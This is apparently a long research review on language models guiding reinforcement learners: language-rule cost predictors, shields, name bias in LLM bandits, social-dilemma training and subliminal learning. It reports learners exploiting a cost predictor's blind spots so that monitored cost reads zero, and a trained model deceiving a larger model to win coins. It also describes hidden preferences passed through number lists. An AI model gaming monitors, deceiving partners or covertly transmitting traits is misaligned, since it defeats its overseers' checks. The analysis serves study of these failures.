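1. A person writes a rule, for example that robots must avoid blue circles and each other.
2. A language model condenses the rule into one clear sentence.
3. An encoder, a smaller language model based on BERT, converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. A hand-written program describes each agent's observation in words and drops unimportant details. The encoder converts this description into an embedding too.
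5. SMALL calculates a score s for the similarity of the two embeddings.
6. Another language model reads the rule and the description, and answers whether the agent has broken the rule. The flag v is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

The predicted cost for that agent at that step is

ĉ = v × max(0, s)

The researchers trained the encoder on sets of three rules, two that forbid the same thing and one that forbids something else. This moved the embeddings of the two matching rules closer together.

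The similarity score measures how relevant a rule is to a situation, but it also sets the size of the penalty. If two wordings of a rule against water score 0.9 and 0.3 for the same description of a robot in water, the penalty is three times as large under the first wording.

The model that gives the yes or no answer relies on the description of one agent at one moment, so it can't check rules that depend on earlier events, such as a rule that a robot may touch lava at most three times. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) handled such rules for single learners in *From Text to Trajectory* by training a predictor on whole sequences of observations and actions.

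### The price of breaking a rule

Let J_r be the team's expected discounted reward, J_c its expected discounted cost and d the cost it may incur. The aim is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

SMALL uses the predicted costs of all the agents to calculate J_c, and the learners then maximise

J_r(π) − λ J_c(π)

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for a violation. In the standard method, λ rises while the cost exceeds the budget d and falls while the cost is below d. The 2024 preprint of the SMALL paper gives a starting value of 0.78 and a step size of 0.00001. If each update adds the step size times the excess cost, a team that is 10 over budget raises λ by 0.0001 per update, which brings it only to 0.88 after a thousand updates. The penalty may therefore have stayed almost fixed, in which case a team that gains more than the penalty by breaking a rule has a reason to break it.

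### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues built a set of test environments called LaMaSafe:

| Environment | Task | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Two agents each look for a ball | Entering forbidden terrain, colliding |
| Goal | Simulated robots travel to changing targets | Touching forbidden objects, colliding |
| Highway | Five learners drive among five other cars | Breaking one of four rules from the UK Highway Code, colliding |

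They added SMALL to MAPPO and to HAPPO, a related method that gives each agent its own policy. For comparison, they trained teams with ordinary MAPPO and HAPPO. These teams received the rule's embedding as an input but no penalty for breaking the rule, so they had no incentive to obey it.

Wang and colleagues report far fewer violations with SMALL in all three environments, usually with little loss of reward. On the highway, reward fell by about 10–15% in some cases. They give exact figures for two four-legged robots on the easy level of Goal, averaged over three training runs:

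| Method | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 22.4 ± 4.0 |
| SMALL with HAPPO | 11.6 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
| Without fine-tuning the encoder | 6.3 ± 3.4 | 10.5 ± 3.9 |
| Without the program that shortens descriptions | 7.9 ± 3.1 | 9.6 ± 4.0 |
| Without the checking language model | 12.5 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 3.7 |
| Without the flag v | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |
| With a random vector as the rule's embedding | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 34.5 ± 5.8 |

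SMALL cut violations by 74% and reward by 7%, but some details behind these figures are unclear. The paper defines the reward in Goal as minus the distance to the target, which can never be positive, yet every reward in the table is positive. The paper also names Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters as the checking model, while the preprint gives Llama 3 with eight billion parameters as its example. Both report the same results for SMALL and the four versions with a part removed.

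Wang and colleagues present the random vector as evidence that SMALL's success depends on understanding language. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector has a similarity close to zero with almost any description. If the researchers also used that vector to calculate the penalty, the penalty would nearly vanish even when the checking model correctly detected a violation. The test would then show only that teams break more rules when violations are barely penalized. Replacing the rule with a meaningful but irrelevant one would cause a similar problem, because it would also change what the team is penalized for. A better test would measure how often the predicted violations match the real ones.

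The simulator already counts real violations, and the researchers used those counts to evaluate the trained teams. They could also have compared the counts with the checking model's answers, but the paper does not report how accurate those answers were.

The preprint includes a more demanding comparison, with four robots on the hard level of Goal, in which the competing learners received penalties based on real violations. SMALL mostly did as well or slightly worse, and occasionally better. Wang and colleagues suspect that it sometimes did better because its predictor wrongly accepted risky but rewarding moves, such as passing close to a hazard. They describe this as encouraging bold strategies, "even if it means breaking the rules", which would be a fault in a system meant to enforce them.

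### Many wordings of the same rule

The preprint lists 83 rules for Grid and 86 for Goal. All the Grid rules forbid water and collisions but allow lava and grass. One Grid layout consists of lava with a single safe path through it, yet crossing the lava would break none of these rules. Either the researchers used other rules for that layout or only collisions counted as violations.

The Goal rules are meant to keep robots away from blue circles and from each other. Fifty of them are literal, and 36 are riddles, such as "Do not wander into the pools of the sky fallen to earth." The results are not reported separately for the two groups. If the checking model misinterpreted a riddle and output "no", the team would receive no penalty for entering a blue circle in that training episode. The team could still learn to avoid blue circles from episodes with clearer rules.

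Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on a separate set of rules, so the rules on these lists were new to it. But they did not train a team on some rules and then test it on others. Since every rule on a list has the same intended meaning, a team could do well by always avoiding water or blue circles, regardless of the sentence it receives. The researchers could test whether a team follows the rule it is given by switching a trained team from a rule against water to one against lava.

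### Missed violations and false alarms

The checking model can answer no when an agent has broken the rule, which is a missed violation, or yes when it hasn't, which is a false alarm. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut through a forbidden zone. The shortcut earns one point more than the safe route, each crossing counts as one violation, and λ is 1.5. With a perfect predictor, the shortcut is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the robot learns the safe route. Missed violations change the result:

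| Predictor | Average penalty | Net gain from the shortcut | Route learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.5 | −0.5 | Safe |
| Misses 20% of crossings at random | 1.2 | −0.2 | Safe |
| Misses 40% of crossings at random | 0.9 | +0.1 | Shortcut |
| Misses every crossing in one zone out of five | 0 in that zone, 1.5 in the others | +1 in that zone, −0.5 in the others | Shortcut in that zone only |

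If robots start by crossing all five zones equally often, the last predictor also misses 20% of crossings. But the robots then learn to cross only where the predictor fails. After training, it misses all the remaining violations, so the predicted cost is zero, and anyone monitoring only that cost would conclude that the team was perfectly safe.

A multiplier that can rise far enough will correct random misses. With 40% of crossings missed, the average penalty outweighs the gain from the shortcut once λ exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The multiplier can't correct the last case, where the predicted cost is zero and so the penalty is zero for any λ. Even when the multiplier works as intended, it controls only the predicted cost. If the budget allows six predicted violations and 40% of violations are missed at random, the team can commit ten real ones.

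Suppose the predictor sometimes wrongly flags a permitted act that is worth one point. With λ at 1.5, the robot gives up the act if the predictor flags it more than two thirds of the time. With λ at 5, it does so at any rate above 20%. Raising λ helps against random misses but makes false alarms more harmful. False alarms can also push the predicted cost over the budget, which raises λ further until the team abandons the useful act.

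The descriptions in Grid could cause such errors. When an agent stands beside forbidden terrain, the program reports a hazard nearby, and a checking model might mistake this for a violation. If the rule forbids lava and the only permitted route is a narrow path with lava alongside, the model would then penalise every step of that route.

The version of SMALL without the flag v gives some idea of the damage. It penalizes the robots whenever a situation resembles the rule, even if they haven't broken it. Their reward fell by more than half, while violations fell by only one, well within the variation between runs. The paper describes the version without the checking model as also relying on the encoder alone, but that version kept its reward and had more violations. The paper doesn't explain how the two versions differ.

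If a predictor misses a fraction m of violations and raises false alarms at a rate f, the average penalty is 1 − m for breaking the rule and f for obeying it, as a share of the intended penalty. The difference is 1 − m − f, so with m = 0.3 and f = 0.2, only half the intended penalty remains. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the same factor for automatic checkers that reward language models for correct answers. It reviews 58 studies and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a learner can trigger may make training stall or collapse. In one experiment it describes, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In the same study, learners did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

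Learners may also find a way around false alarms. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected every answer in English, and one language model learned to answer in Chinese. A robot could likewise detour around a zone that the predictor wrongly flags, if another route exists.

The ordinary reward counteracts false alarms, because the team loses points when it avoids a useful act. It doesn't correct missed violations and often reinforces them, since people usually forbid acts that would otherwise be rewarded. A missed violation is also harder to notice because it raises the score.

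Every agent in a team may learn the same loophole, because one model judges them all. But SMALL checks each agent separately, so agents can also learn to behave differently from one another. If two robots collide and the model flags only A for breaking the rule, only A has a reason to give way. The team could adopt this as a convention, although the written rule applies equally to both.

### A shield blocks the act

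Even an accurate penalty only discourages violations. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tried raising the penalty for collisions between two robots. Higher penalties did not reliably prevent collisions, and on two of four maps, some learners avoided the risk by not going to their targets.

Their alternative, a shield, prevents forbidden joint actions. Someone writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "two robots never occupy the same cell", and supplies a rough model of how actions can lead to violations. Before training, a program calculates the set of situations from which the team can always continue safely. During training, the shield checks each joint action and replaces it if it would lead outside this set, changing as few agents' actions as possible. For example, if one robot stays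 in its cell and its neighbour tries to enter, the shield makes the neighbour stay put and gives it a penalty. The shield overrides the agents' choices according to a fixed rule rather than a language model's judgement.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested teams of four agents in two navigation tasks. During 20,000 training episodes, teams without a shield collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. Teams with shields never collided, though they earned less reward in the second task. On the grid maps, a single shield for the whole team required too much computation with more than two agents, so the researchers used several shields for the larger teams, each covering one area.

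| | SMALL's predicted cost | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | A written rule, descriptions of observations and language models | A formal rule and a model that covers every way to break it |
| Guarantees | Nothing about the number of violations | No violations while the shield is active, if the rule and model are correct |
| Effect of a missed violation | The forbidden act is free | The shield allows the forbidden act |
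| Effect of a false alarm | The useful act costs more | The useful act is impossible |

Like eSpark's masks, shields can remove good joint actions if they restrict each agent separately. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The joint action is unsafe only if both choose 1, and the best result comes when the first chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent's mask must guarantee safety whatever the other agent does, both agents can choose only 0, which rules out the best result.

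Adalat and colleagues solve this with contracts. If the second agent's mask commits it to always choosing 0, the first agent may safely choose 1. A program checks the whole set of commitments before training. The team then tries the approved contracts and favours those that bring more reward. The agents don't need to communicate while they act. In three of the six test environments, contracts could enforce the chosen rule but ordinary separate shields could not. The guarantee depends on a finite model that captures everything relevant to the rule, and finding contracts can take a long search. In a task with a line of cars, only 22 of 12,001 candidates passed the check.

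Wang and colleagues suggest combining SMALL with shields. The predicted cost could then discourage actions that are hard to define formally, while a shield blocks the most dangerous actions. Someone would still have to translate the shield's part of the written rule into logic. If a language model did this, people could correct the formula before training began, as they can with eSpark's code.

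## Semantic bandits: how action names bias a language model's choices

A guide has to judge actions before the learners have tried them, usually from a verbal description. Austin and colleagues measured how much the words alone can sway a language model's judgement. The models in their experiments chose actions themselves rather than guiding learners, so the results show a bias that a guide could pass on, but not that any learner has inherited it.

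### Three actions and ten turns

A bandit problem is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown average payouts and has a limited number of turns. On each turn, the player must choose between testing a new machine (exploration) and playing the best one found so far (exploitation).

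Regret is the reward that the player misses by not choosing the best action every time. If μ* is the best action's average reward and μ(aₜ) that of the action chosen at turn t, the total regret after T turns is

R = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

Austin and colleagues divide this by the largest possible regret, so a player who always chooses the best action scores 0 and one who always chooses the worst action scores 1. Random choices here score 0.5 on average.

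In the main experiment, three actions give 75, 50 and 25 points, and the model has ten turns. The rewards don't vary, so one trial reveals an action's value. The classical method UCB1 adds a bonus to the average reward of actions it has rarely tried. Here it tries all three once and then stays with the best. Compared with choosing the best action every turn, it loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 points. The largest possible loss is 500 points, so its regret is 0.15. A player can get a lower regret only by leaving at least one of the worse actions untried.

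The researchers gave the actions four kinds of names:

| Kind of name | Pays 75 | Pays 50 | Pays 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral codes | f4tjo5 | 88pdak | 4y11s9 |
| Ranks | Highest Reward | Intermediate Reward | Lowest Reward |
| Sentiment words | excellent | standard | awful |
| World knowledge (farming) | Productive Grassland | Rocky Hills | Arid Desert |

These names help the player, but in the misleading version, the best and worst actions swap names. The researchers set the problem in three scenarios: a plain bandit, a farmer choosing fields, and a shop recommending clothes. In the shop, the model also learns about the customer's climate, and the actions are named after garments such as a flannel shirt or a tank top. Every prompt listed the actions in shuffled order, with the number of times the model had chosen each one and its average reward so far. The researchers ran each condition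 ten times.

### When names outweigh rewards

The table gives the average regret with helpful and then with misleading names:

| Names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bandit, neutral codes | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Plain bandit, ranks | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.13 / 0.27 |
| Plain bandit, sentiment | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Clothing, neutral codes | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
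| Clothing, ranks | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Clothing, sentiment | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Clothing, world knowledge | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |

With helpful ranks in the plain bandit, Qwen chose "Highest Reward" at every turn of every run. With misleading ranks it began the same way. Its average loss over the first three turns was 147.5 points out of 150, which means it chose the worst action 29 times out of 30. By the end it had done much worse than random choice.

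Action names that state a rank are an extreme case, because "Highest Reward" is a false statement about what the model is supposed to find out. A payout of 25 doesn't show that the label is false, since the model can't know that 25 is low until it tries another action. A person who trusted the label might make the same mistake. The clothing results are more worrying because the names are ordinary and the expectation behind them (flannel for cold weather) is sensible.

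OLMo's regret of 1.00 means it chose the worst action at every turn of all ten runs. The names determined which action it got stuck on, but OLMo hardly explored in the clothing scene even with neutral codes, trying 1.2 actions on average. Its regret of 0.47 with those codes is about what a player would get by picking an action at random and staying with it.

Gemini usually tried everything once, as UCB1 does. It failed mainly when the garments were misleading, and the paper reproduces its reasoning from one such run. The climate was cold, but the tank top was worth 75. By the sixth turn, Gemini had tried a midweight T-shirt, which earned 50, and the flannel shirt, which earned 25. It called the untried tank top "a poor candidate for exploration" because of the cold. At the next turn it returned to the flannel shirt, reasoning that flannel suits the climate.

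Gemini's resistance elsewhere may be partly due to the set-up, because the researchers limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning per turn but set no limit for Gemini. Size alone doesn't explain the differences. With misleading ranks in the plain bandit, regret was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, 0.49 for the 14B version and 0.79 for the 32B version. Adding two more actions raised Gemini's regret in the same test from 0.27 to 0.60, but the other combinations of model and scene showed no consistent change. Each condition had ten runs, so small differences could be due to chance, though the gap between 0.00 and 0.79 could not.

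### Negative rewards and warnings

Austin and colleagues also ran the test with 100 subtracted from each payout, giving −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the actions are the same, so a regret of 0.15 still means trying each action once, but the models behaved quite differently. With misleading ranks in the plain bandit, regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 for Qwen and to 0.28 for OLMo. Qwen also lost the benefit of helpful ranks, and its regret rose from 0.00 to 0.15. Misleading garments remained a problem, with a regret of 0.46 for Qwen and 0.27 for Gemini.

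In a separate test, the researchers forced the model to start with the action whose name it favoured, set the reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether it switched. Qwen and OLMo were far more likely to switch after a reward below zero. The size of the reward had no clear effect. The researchers suspect that models have learned from text to associate good rewards with positive numbers. If so, a guide might change its advice sooner when feedback is given as costs rather than profits, even if the task is the same.

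They then tried two additions to the prompt. The first warned that action names might be misleading, and the second added an instruction to explore. The effect on regret varied a good deal:

| Case | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain bandit, helpful ranks | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, plain bandit, misleading ranks | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, farming, misleading world knowledge | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
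| OLMo, clothing, misleading ranks | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Gemini, clothing, misleading world knowledge | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The warning alone was enough for Gemini, barely helped OLMo, and made Qwen worse in the farming scene. The instruction to explore worked more reliably against misleading names, but it also made the models waste turns on poor actions when the names were right. Whoever writes the prompt can't know whether the names are misleading without knowing the rewards.

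### Order and comparison

Irrelevant details other than names can also affect a model's choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek choose between Planet X and Planet Y 100 times per run. Both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. The models almost always started with X and rarely switched after a failure. At the least random setting, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. People in an earlier study split their choices about evenly.

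The prompt always mentioned X first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the letter from that of its position. The habit didn't lower the models' reward, because both planets were equally good. If a guide had the same habit, the order in which actions were listed could determine a team's convention, and the team's reward would look normal.

*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral for relative valuation, using slot machines that appeared in fixed groups, mostly pairs. Suppose one pair pays 20 and 15, and another pays 35 and 30. A player who remembers only which machine paid more in each pair will prefer the 20 to the 30 when offered both. The models showed this bias, especially when the prompt stated which machine had done better in each round. Adding these comparisons to the prompt raised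 accuracy in the familiar groups from 75% to 82% but lowered it in new pairings from 77% to 73%. A guide that reads which mask did best in a round might likewise overrate a mask that was only compared with weak ones.

### From choosing actions to guiding learners

Learners can inherit a bias from an action's name only if the name shifts the guide's judgement, that judgement affects a mask, a proposal or a reward, and the learners keep the resulting habit after the guidance ends. Austin and colleagues measured only the first step. Their experiment most resembles overrides, in which a language model chooses actions during training. A guide that writes code works under different conditions, and the bias could disappear before it reaches the learners.

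One reason is that such a guide is often given a description of what each action does. *Show-Harness* (2026), in which Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled a robot through six movement commands, suggests that this description matters more than the name. Arbitrary symbols worked almost as well as meaningful names if the prompt explained their physical effects. Without explanations, the model had to work out the symbols by trial, got 23% of them right and succeeded in one episode out of 20. In eSpark, GPT-4 is given the code for the transitions and rewards, and the restocking actions are multiples of demand, so a name is less likely to mislead the model.

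But writing code doesn't automatically remove a false name's influence. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed deliberately obscured programs, wrong but plausible names remained in the reconstructed code. Writing a mask is a different task, but it also requires deciding what a variable means.

eSpark's selection among 16 masks could help too, unless all 16 share the mistake. Qwen's 29 wrong choices out of 30 show how easily that could happen when every attempt starts from the same misleading names.

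Feedback can correct a guide's view of an action only if somebody has tried that action. Gemini had feedback on the flannel shirt and the T-shirt, but none on the tank top. eSpark's GPT-4 similarly gets no feedback on an action that a mask excludes throughout training. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a program to predict how an environment works, then revised it using recorded trials. Revision and further trials greatly improved results in most tasks, raising the success rate on one map with lava from 8% to 83%.

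In a task with stacks of blocks, however, none of the 780 recorded steps showed what happens when the gripper moves past the end of the row. In two of ten runs, the model's program wrongly put the gripper at the opposite end after such a move. The program kept that rule through all three test episodes in both runs, although the agent could collect new data by then. Trials in the environment introduced the same mistake in three other runs.

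### How a guide's errors reach a simple learner

The last step, from a language model's judgement to a learner that is not a language model, is easiest to study in a bandit. Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, asked language models to answer surveys in place of people, for example on which of two vaccines they would choose. A classical bandit learner trained on these answers first and then on real people's answers. The researchers also reversed a share p of the model's answers at random. If an option deserves to win with probability y, its expected score becomes

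(1 − 2p)y + p

With p = 0.3, the difference between a good and a bad option shrinks to 40% of its true size. At 0.5 it vanishes, and beyond that the worse option looks better. The results roughly followed this pattern. The head start helped up to about 30% reversed answers, made no difference near 40% and hurt beyond 50%. Even without reversals, it could be worse than no head start when a model's preferences differed systematically from people's.

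How long such an error lasts depends on what the learner tries. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, let GPT-4o-mini predict the rewards of the actions that the learner had not chosen, and counted each prediction as a fraction w of a real trial. For a simple average of n real rewards and m predictions, the share of the model's bias that remains is

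mw / (n + mw)

With w = 0.1 and 100 rounds, an action that the learner chose 60 times has 40 predictions, and about 6% of the bias remains. An action chosen only twice has 98 predictions, and 83% remains. The bias from wrongly low predictions therefore lasts longest when they lead the learner to avoid the action.

In single runs of 100 rounds, the predictions reduced regret by 19% when the model read news article titles and estimated which one a user would click. They increased regret by 11% in a task about edible and poisonous mushrooms, where the model received raw feature codes. Reducing w whenever the model's predictions were inaccurate did slightly worse on the news task than using no language model. Both bandit studies involve only one learner, so they can't show what happens when teammates adapt to each other's inherited biases.

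### Renaming the actions in a team task

A direct test would involve training the same team several times and changing only the action names that the guide reads, but no published study appears to have done this. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), a language model guided a learner in a simulated cyberattack, partly through masks. The researchers first replaced the simulator's names for actions and computers with generic labels to guard against biases in the model's training data. The guided learner still became so confident in a single action that it had trouble improving, so neutral names don't remove every problem with a guide.

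Six and colleagues came closer to a renaming test. When they replaced the names of environments and objects with less informative labels, their agent earned less reward. A rival method that had access to the true state during training lost less reward, and in some environments it improved, perhaps because the familiar names had been misleading. The intervals around these results are wide. The new labels also often failed to disguise the environment. In 48 of 50 runs, the model's output still mentioned MiniGrid, the collection the tasks came from. The study had one agent and did not focus on action names.

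A small warehouse game would be enough for a first team test. Four robots each choose one of three aisles. They earn 10 points if they all choose the same aisle and nothing otherwise. The learners see the aisles as numbers, while the guide sees the names "main aisle", "side aisle" and "back aisle" and writes a mask that excludes exactly one. The experimenters rotate the names so that each aisle has each name equally often. They also train teams without a guide, teams with random masks, and teams whose guide sees single letters instead of names. *Lomekwi* (2026) supports using letters because, in its tests, made-up words led Claude Opus to invent rules, and the model had trouble keeping track of random strings. The letters and their order should change from run to run because the models preferred Planet X.

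After training, the experimenters remove the masks, let the teams train a little longer and record which aisle each team uses. If names don't matter, about 20 of the 60 teams should settle on the back aisle, give or take four. If only ten did, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the teams would have inherited the guide's preference without losing any reward. In a second version, the back aisle is worth 12 points. A team that settled on another aisle would then get two points fewer per round than it could, and no robot could fix this alone.

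Two variations would show the limits of the bias. The experimenters could state the payouts in the prompt to see whether the names still affect the guide's masks, and they could compare the best of 16 masks with one picked at random. Before training any team, they could also count how often the masks exclude each aisle. If the guide excluded the back aisle no more often than the others, the names would have had no visible effect on its advice.

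## When the learners are language models: what training keeps and what it overwrites

The small networks that eSpark and LAMARL train start with random weights, so a prior can influence them only through a mask, a suggestion or a reward. A language model that learns by reinforcement already has preferences in its weights before the first trial. Nobody can switch these preferences off after training, as eSpark does with its masks, or read them in the code. Training can change them, though. In one set of experiments, reward eliminated cooperative play, and in another, a model picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

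### Games that tempt players to be greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on social dilemmas. In these games each player can gain by being selfish, but both do better if both cooperate. Unlike the cooperative teams in the earlier sections, each player has its own reward. The researchers used three games of ten rounds each:

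- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma:** Each player picks A or B. Two As earn 3 points each and two Bs earn 1 each. A player who picks B against A gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The prompt never names the game.
- **Split No-Comm:** The players divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both know all the values.
- **Trust-and-Split:** The players divide ten coins, each worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines who values them more, so the players exchange messages before they make their requests.

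If the two requests exceed the supply, the program divides the items in proportion to the requests. In Trust-and-Split, two players who always ask for everything get five coins each. Five coins are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins more takes all ten, the average is 50.

The training method was a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. Here it plays K games from the same random starting conditions. A player's advantage in one game is its discounted return G minus the average return in the other games:

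A = G − (1/(K − 1)) Σ G′

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with four to eight billion parameters, all ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began with a higher reward than greedy play brings, then lost that advantage. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy level before falling back, while Llama and Gemma started low and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained players told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins anyway.

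Scoring above the greedy level of 1 point at the start of training doesn't prove that a model had a cooperative habit, because two players who choose at random in the prisoner's dilemma average 2.25 points. Either way, training with reward removed whatever made the models cooperate at first.

The set-up also did little to preserve the starting preferences. Many training programs add a KL penalty that pulls a model towards its original behaviour, as InstructPPO does with its prior. Piche and colleagues set the weight of this penalty to zero in the prisoner's dilemma and to 0.001 in the other games. Suppose a player in Trust-and-Split values the coins at 1 and its partner asks for all ten. Asking for all ten as well gains the player 5 points, or 0.05 after the program divides rewards by 100. If we ignore later rounds and treat the request as a single choice, the formula for a choice under a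 KL penalty multiplies the odds of the greedy request by e^(0.05/0.001), or e⁵⁰, which would outweigh any realistic preference for generosity. The experiments don't show what a stronger penalty would have preserved.

The reward caused the greed, since the same method produced cooperation when each player received the sum of both players' points. The cooperative players averaged 49.9 in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum, but they were easy to exploit. They earned only 17.5 against greedy players, who took 50.6.

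### Rewarding reciprocity

To get players that cooperate without being exploited, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. It replaces player 1's advantage at round t with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

where A₂ is the other player's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term, and the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. The sum is positive if player 1 has recently done well, and training then favours actions that help player 2. If player 1 has done badly, training favours actions that hurt player 2.

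Trust-and-Split uses β = 2 and γ = 0.96. Suppose Alice asks for all the coins, which has an advantage of 0.1 for her and −1 for Bob. If Bob was greedy in the previous round and Alice's advantage there was −1, the extra term is 2 × 0.96 × (−1) × 0.96 × (−1) = +1.84, so training reinforces her retaliation. If Bob was generous and her advantage was +1, the extra term is −1.84, so training discourages the same request.

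The players also practised against earlier versions of themselves. The table gives average points per round for Qwen 2.5 over eight training runs:

| Game | Two greedy players | Two Advantage Alignment players | Advantage Alignment against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 109.8 ± 17.5 | 82.0 against 86.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 ± 8.5 | 26.2 against 30.0 |

In a smaller test with three runs, the prisoner's dilemma players averaged 2.96 out of 3, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. The large spread in the table comes partly from failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.

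The trained players also resisted exploitation by a new opponent. A new model trained with ordinary GRPO against a frozen Advantage Alignment player learned to cooperate. A new model trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort, learned to cheat. For instance, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this.

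The remedy may not work for every model. With the settings chosen for Qwen, all three runs with Olmo 3 ended in malformed output. Advantage Alignment also needs the partner's advantages during training, so it is a form of centralised training.

Training on ordinary tasks can also change how much a model cooperates. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models at three stages: after pretraining on text, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and after further optimisation for preferences or rewards. In one game, a player can pay to benefit two others. When shown up to forty past rounds, the pretrained models paid about 54% of the time, the fine-tuned ones 14% and the fully trained ones 10%. Most of the drop in this game came with supervised fine-tuning. But the pretrained models may have been choosing almost at random, since their rate was close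 to 50% and barely changed when the researchers more than halved the benefit of paying.

### A love of cats in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a way for one language model to pass on a preference without mentioning it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, explain the design:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls."
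2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers, and a program discards any answer that contains anything else.
3. A "student" starts from the same base model, without the instruction, and trains to reproduce the teacher's numbers.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which Qwen 2.5 with seven billion parameters named the cat in 3.1% of answers before training and in 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love cats. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction named the cat in 2.9% of answers, so training on numbers alone did not cause the increase.

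An experiment with a small image network shows why the common starting point matters. Li and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits. The network also had extra outputs that were not used for the task or trained directly. They then trained a student to match only these extra outputs on images of random noise, without any digits or labels. The student classified 75.2% of real digits correctly if it started with the teacher's initial random weights, but 9.5%, about the same as guessing, if it started with different ones.

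The explanation is easiest to follow for a single small training step. Let g be the gradient of the teacher's error with respect to its ten digit scores. Let M be a matrix that describes how the shared layers link the extra outputs on noise to the digit scores. Li and colleagues show that matching the extra outputs changes the student's digit scores by approximately

Δz = −c M Mᵀ g

where c is the product of the two learning rates. If teacher and student start from the same weights, g and M are the same for both. The student's error on digits then changes by about

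g · Δz = −c |Mᵀ g|²

which can't be positive. To a first approximation, the step makes the student better at recognising digits or leaves it unchanged. With different starting weights, the two matrices no longer match, so nothing forces the product to be a square. Over many steps the effect is weak and noisy, but it accumulates.

### How far the effect reaches

Subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen students on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when training changed all its weights, and 87% of the time when training changed only a rank-1 adapter, the smallest version of a set of added weights. With 500,000 lists, changing all the weights also produced a strong preference for cats.

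These figures come from the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so they show how strong the effect can get. When the researchers instead chose the rate at which the model best predicted new lists of numbers, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred. A preference for leopards didn't transfer reliably.

The effect is much weaker when the teacher and student come from different model families, but it doesn't always disappear. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student and a Qwen student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher. The Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while the Qwen student did so in 57–80%. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tested four models as both teacher and student, and the original method worked meaningfully in only one, Qwen 2.5. Transfer became much more reliable when they gave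 the teacher its preference by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations instead of by instructing it.

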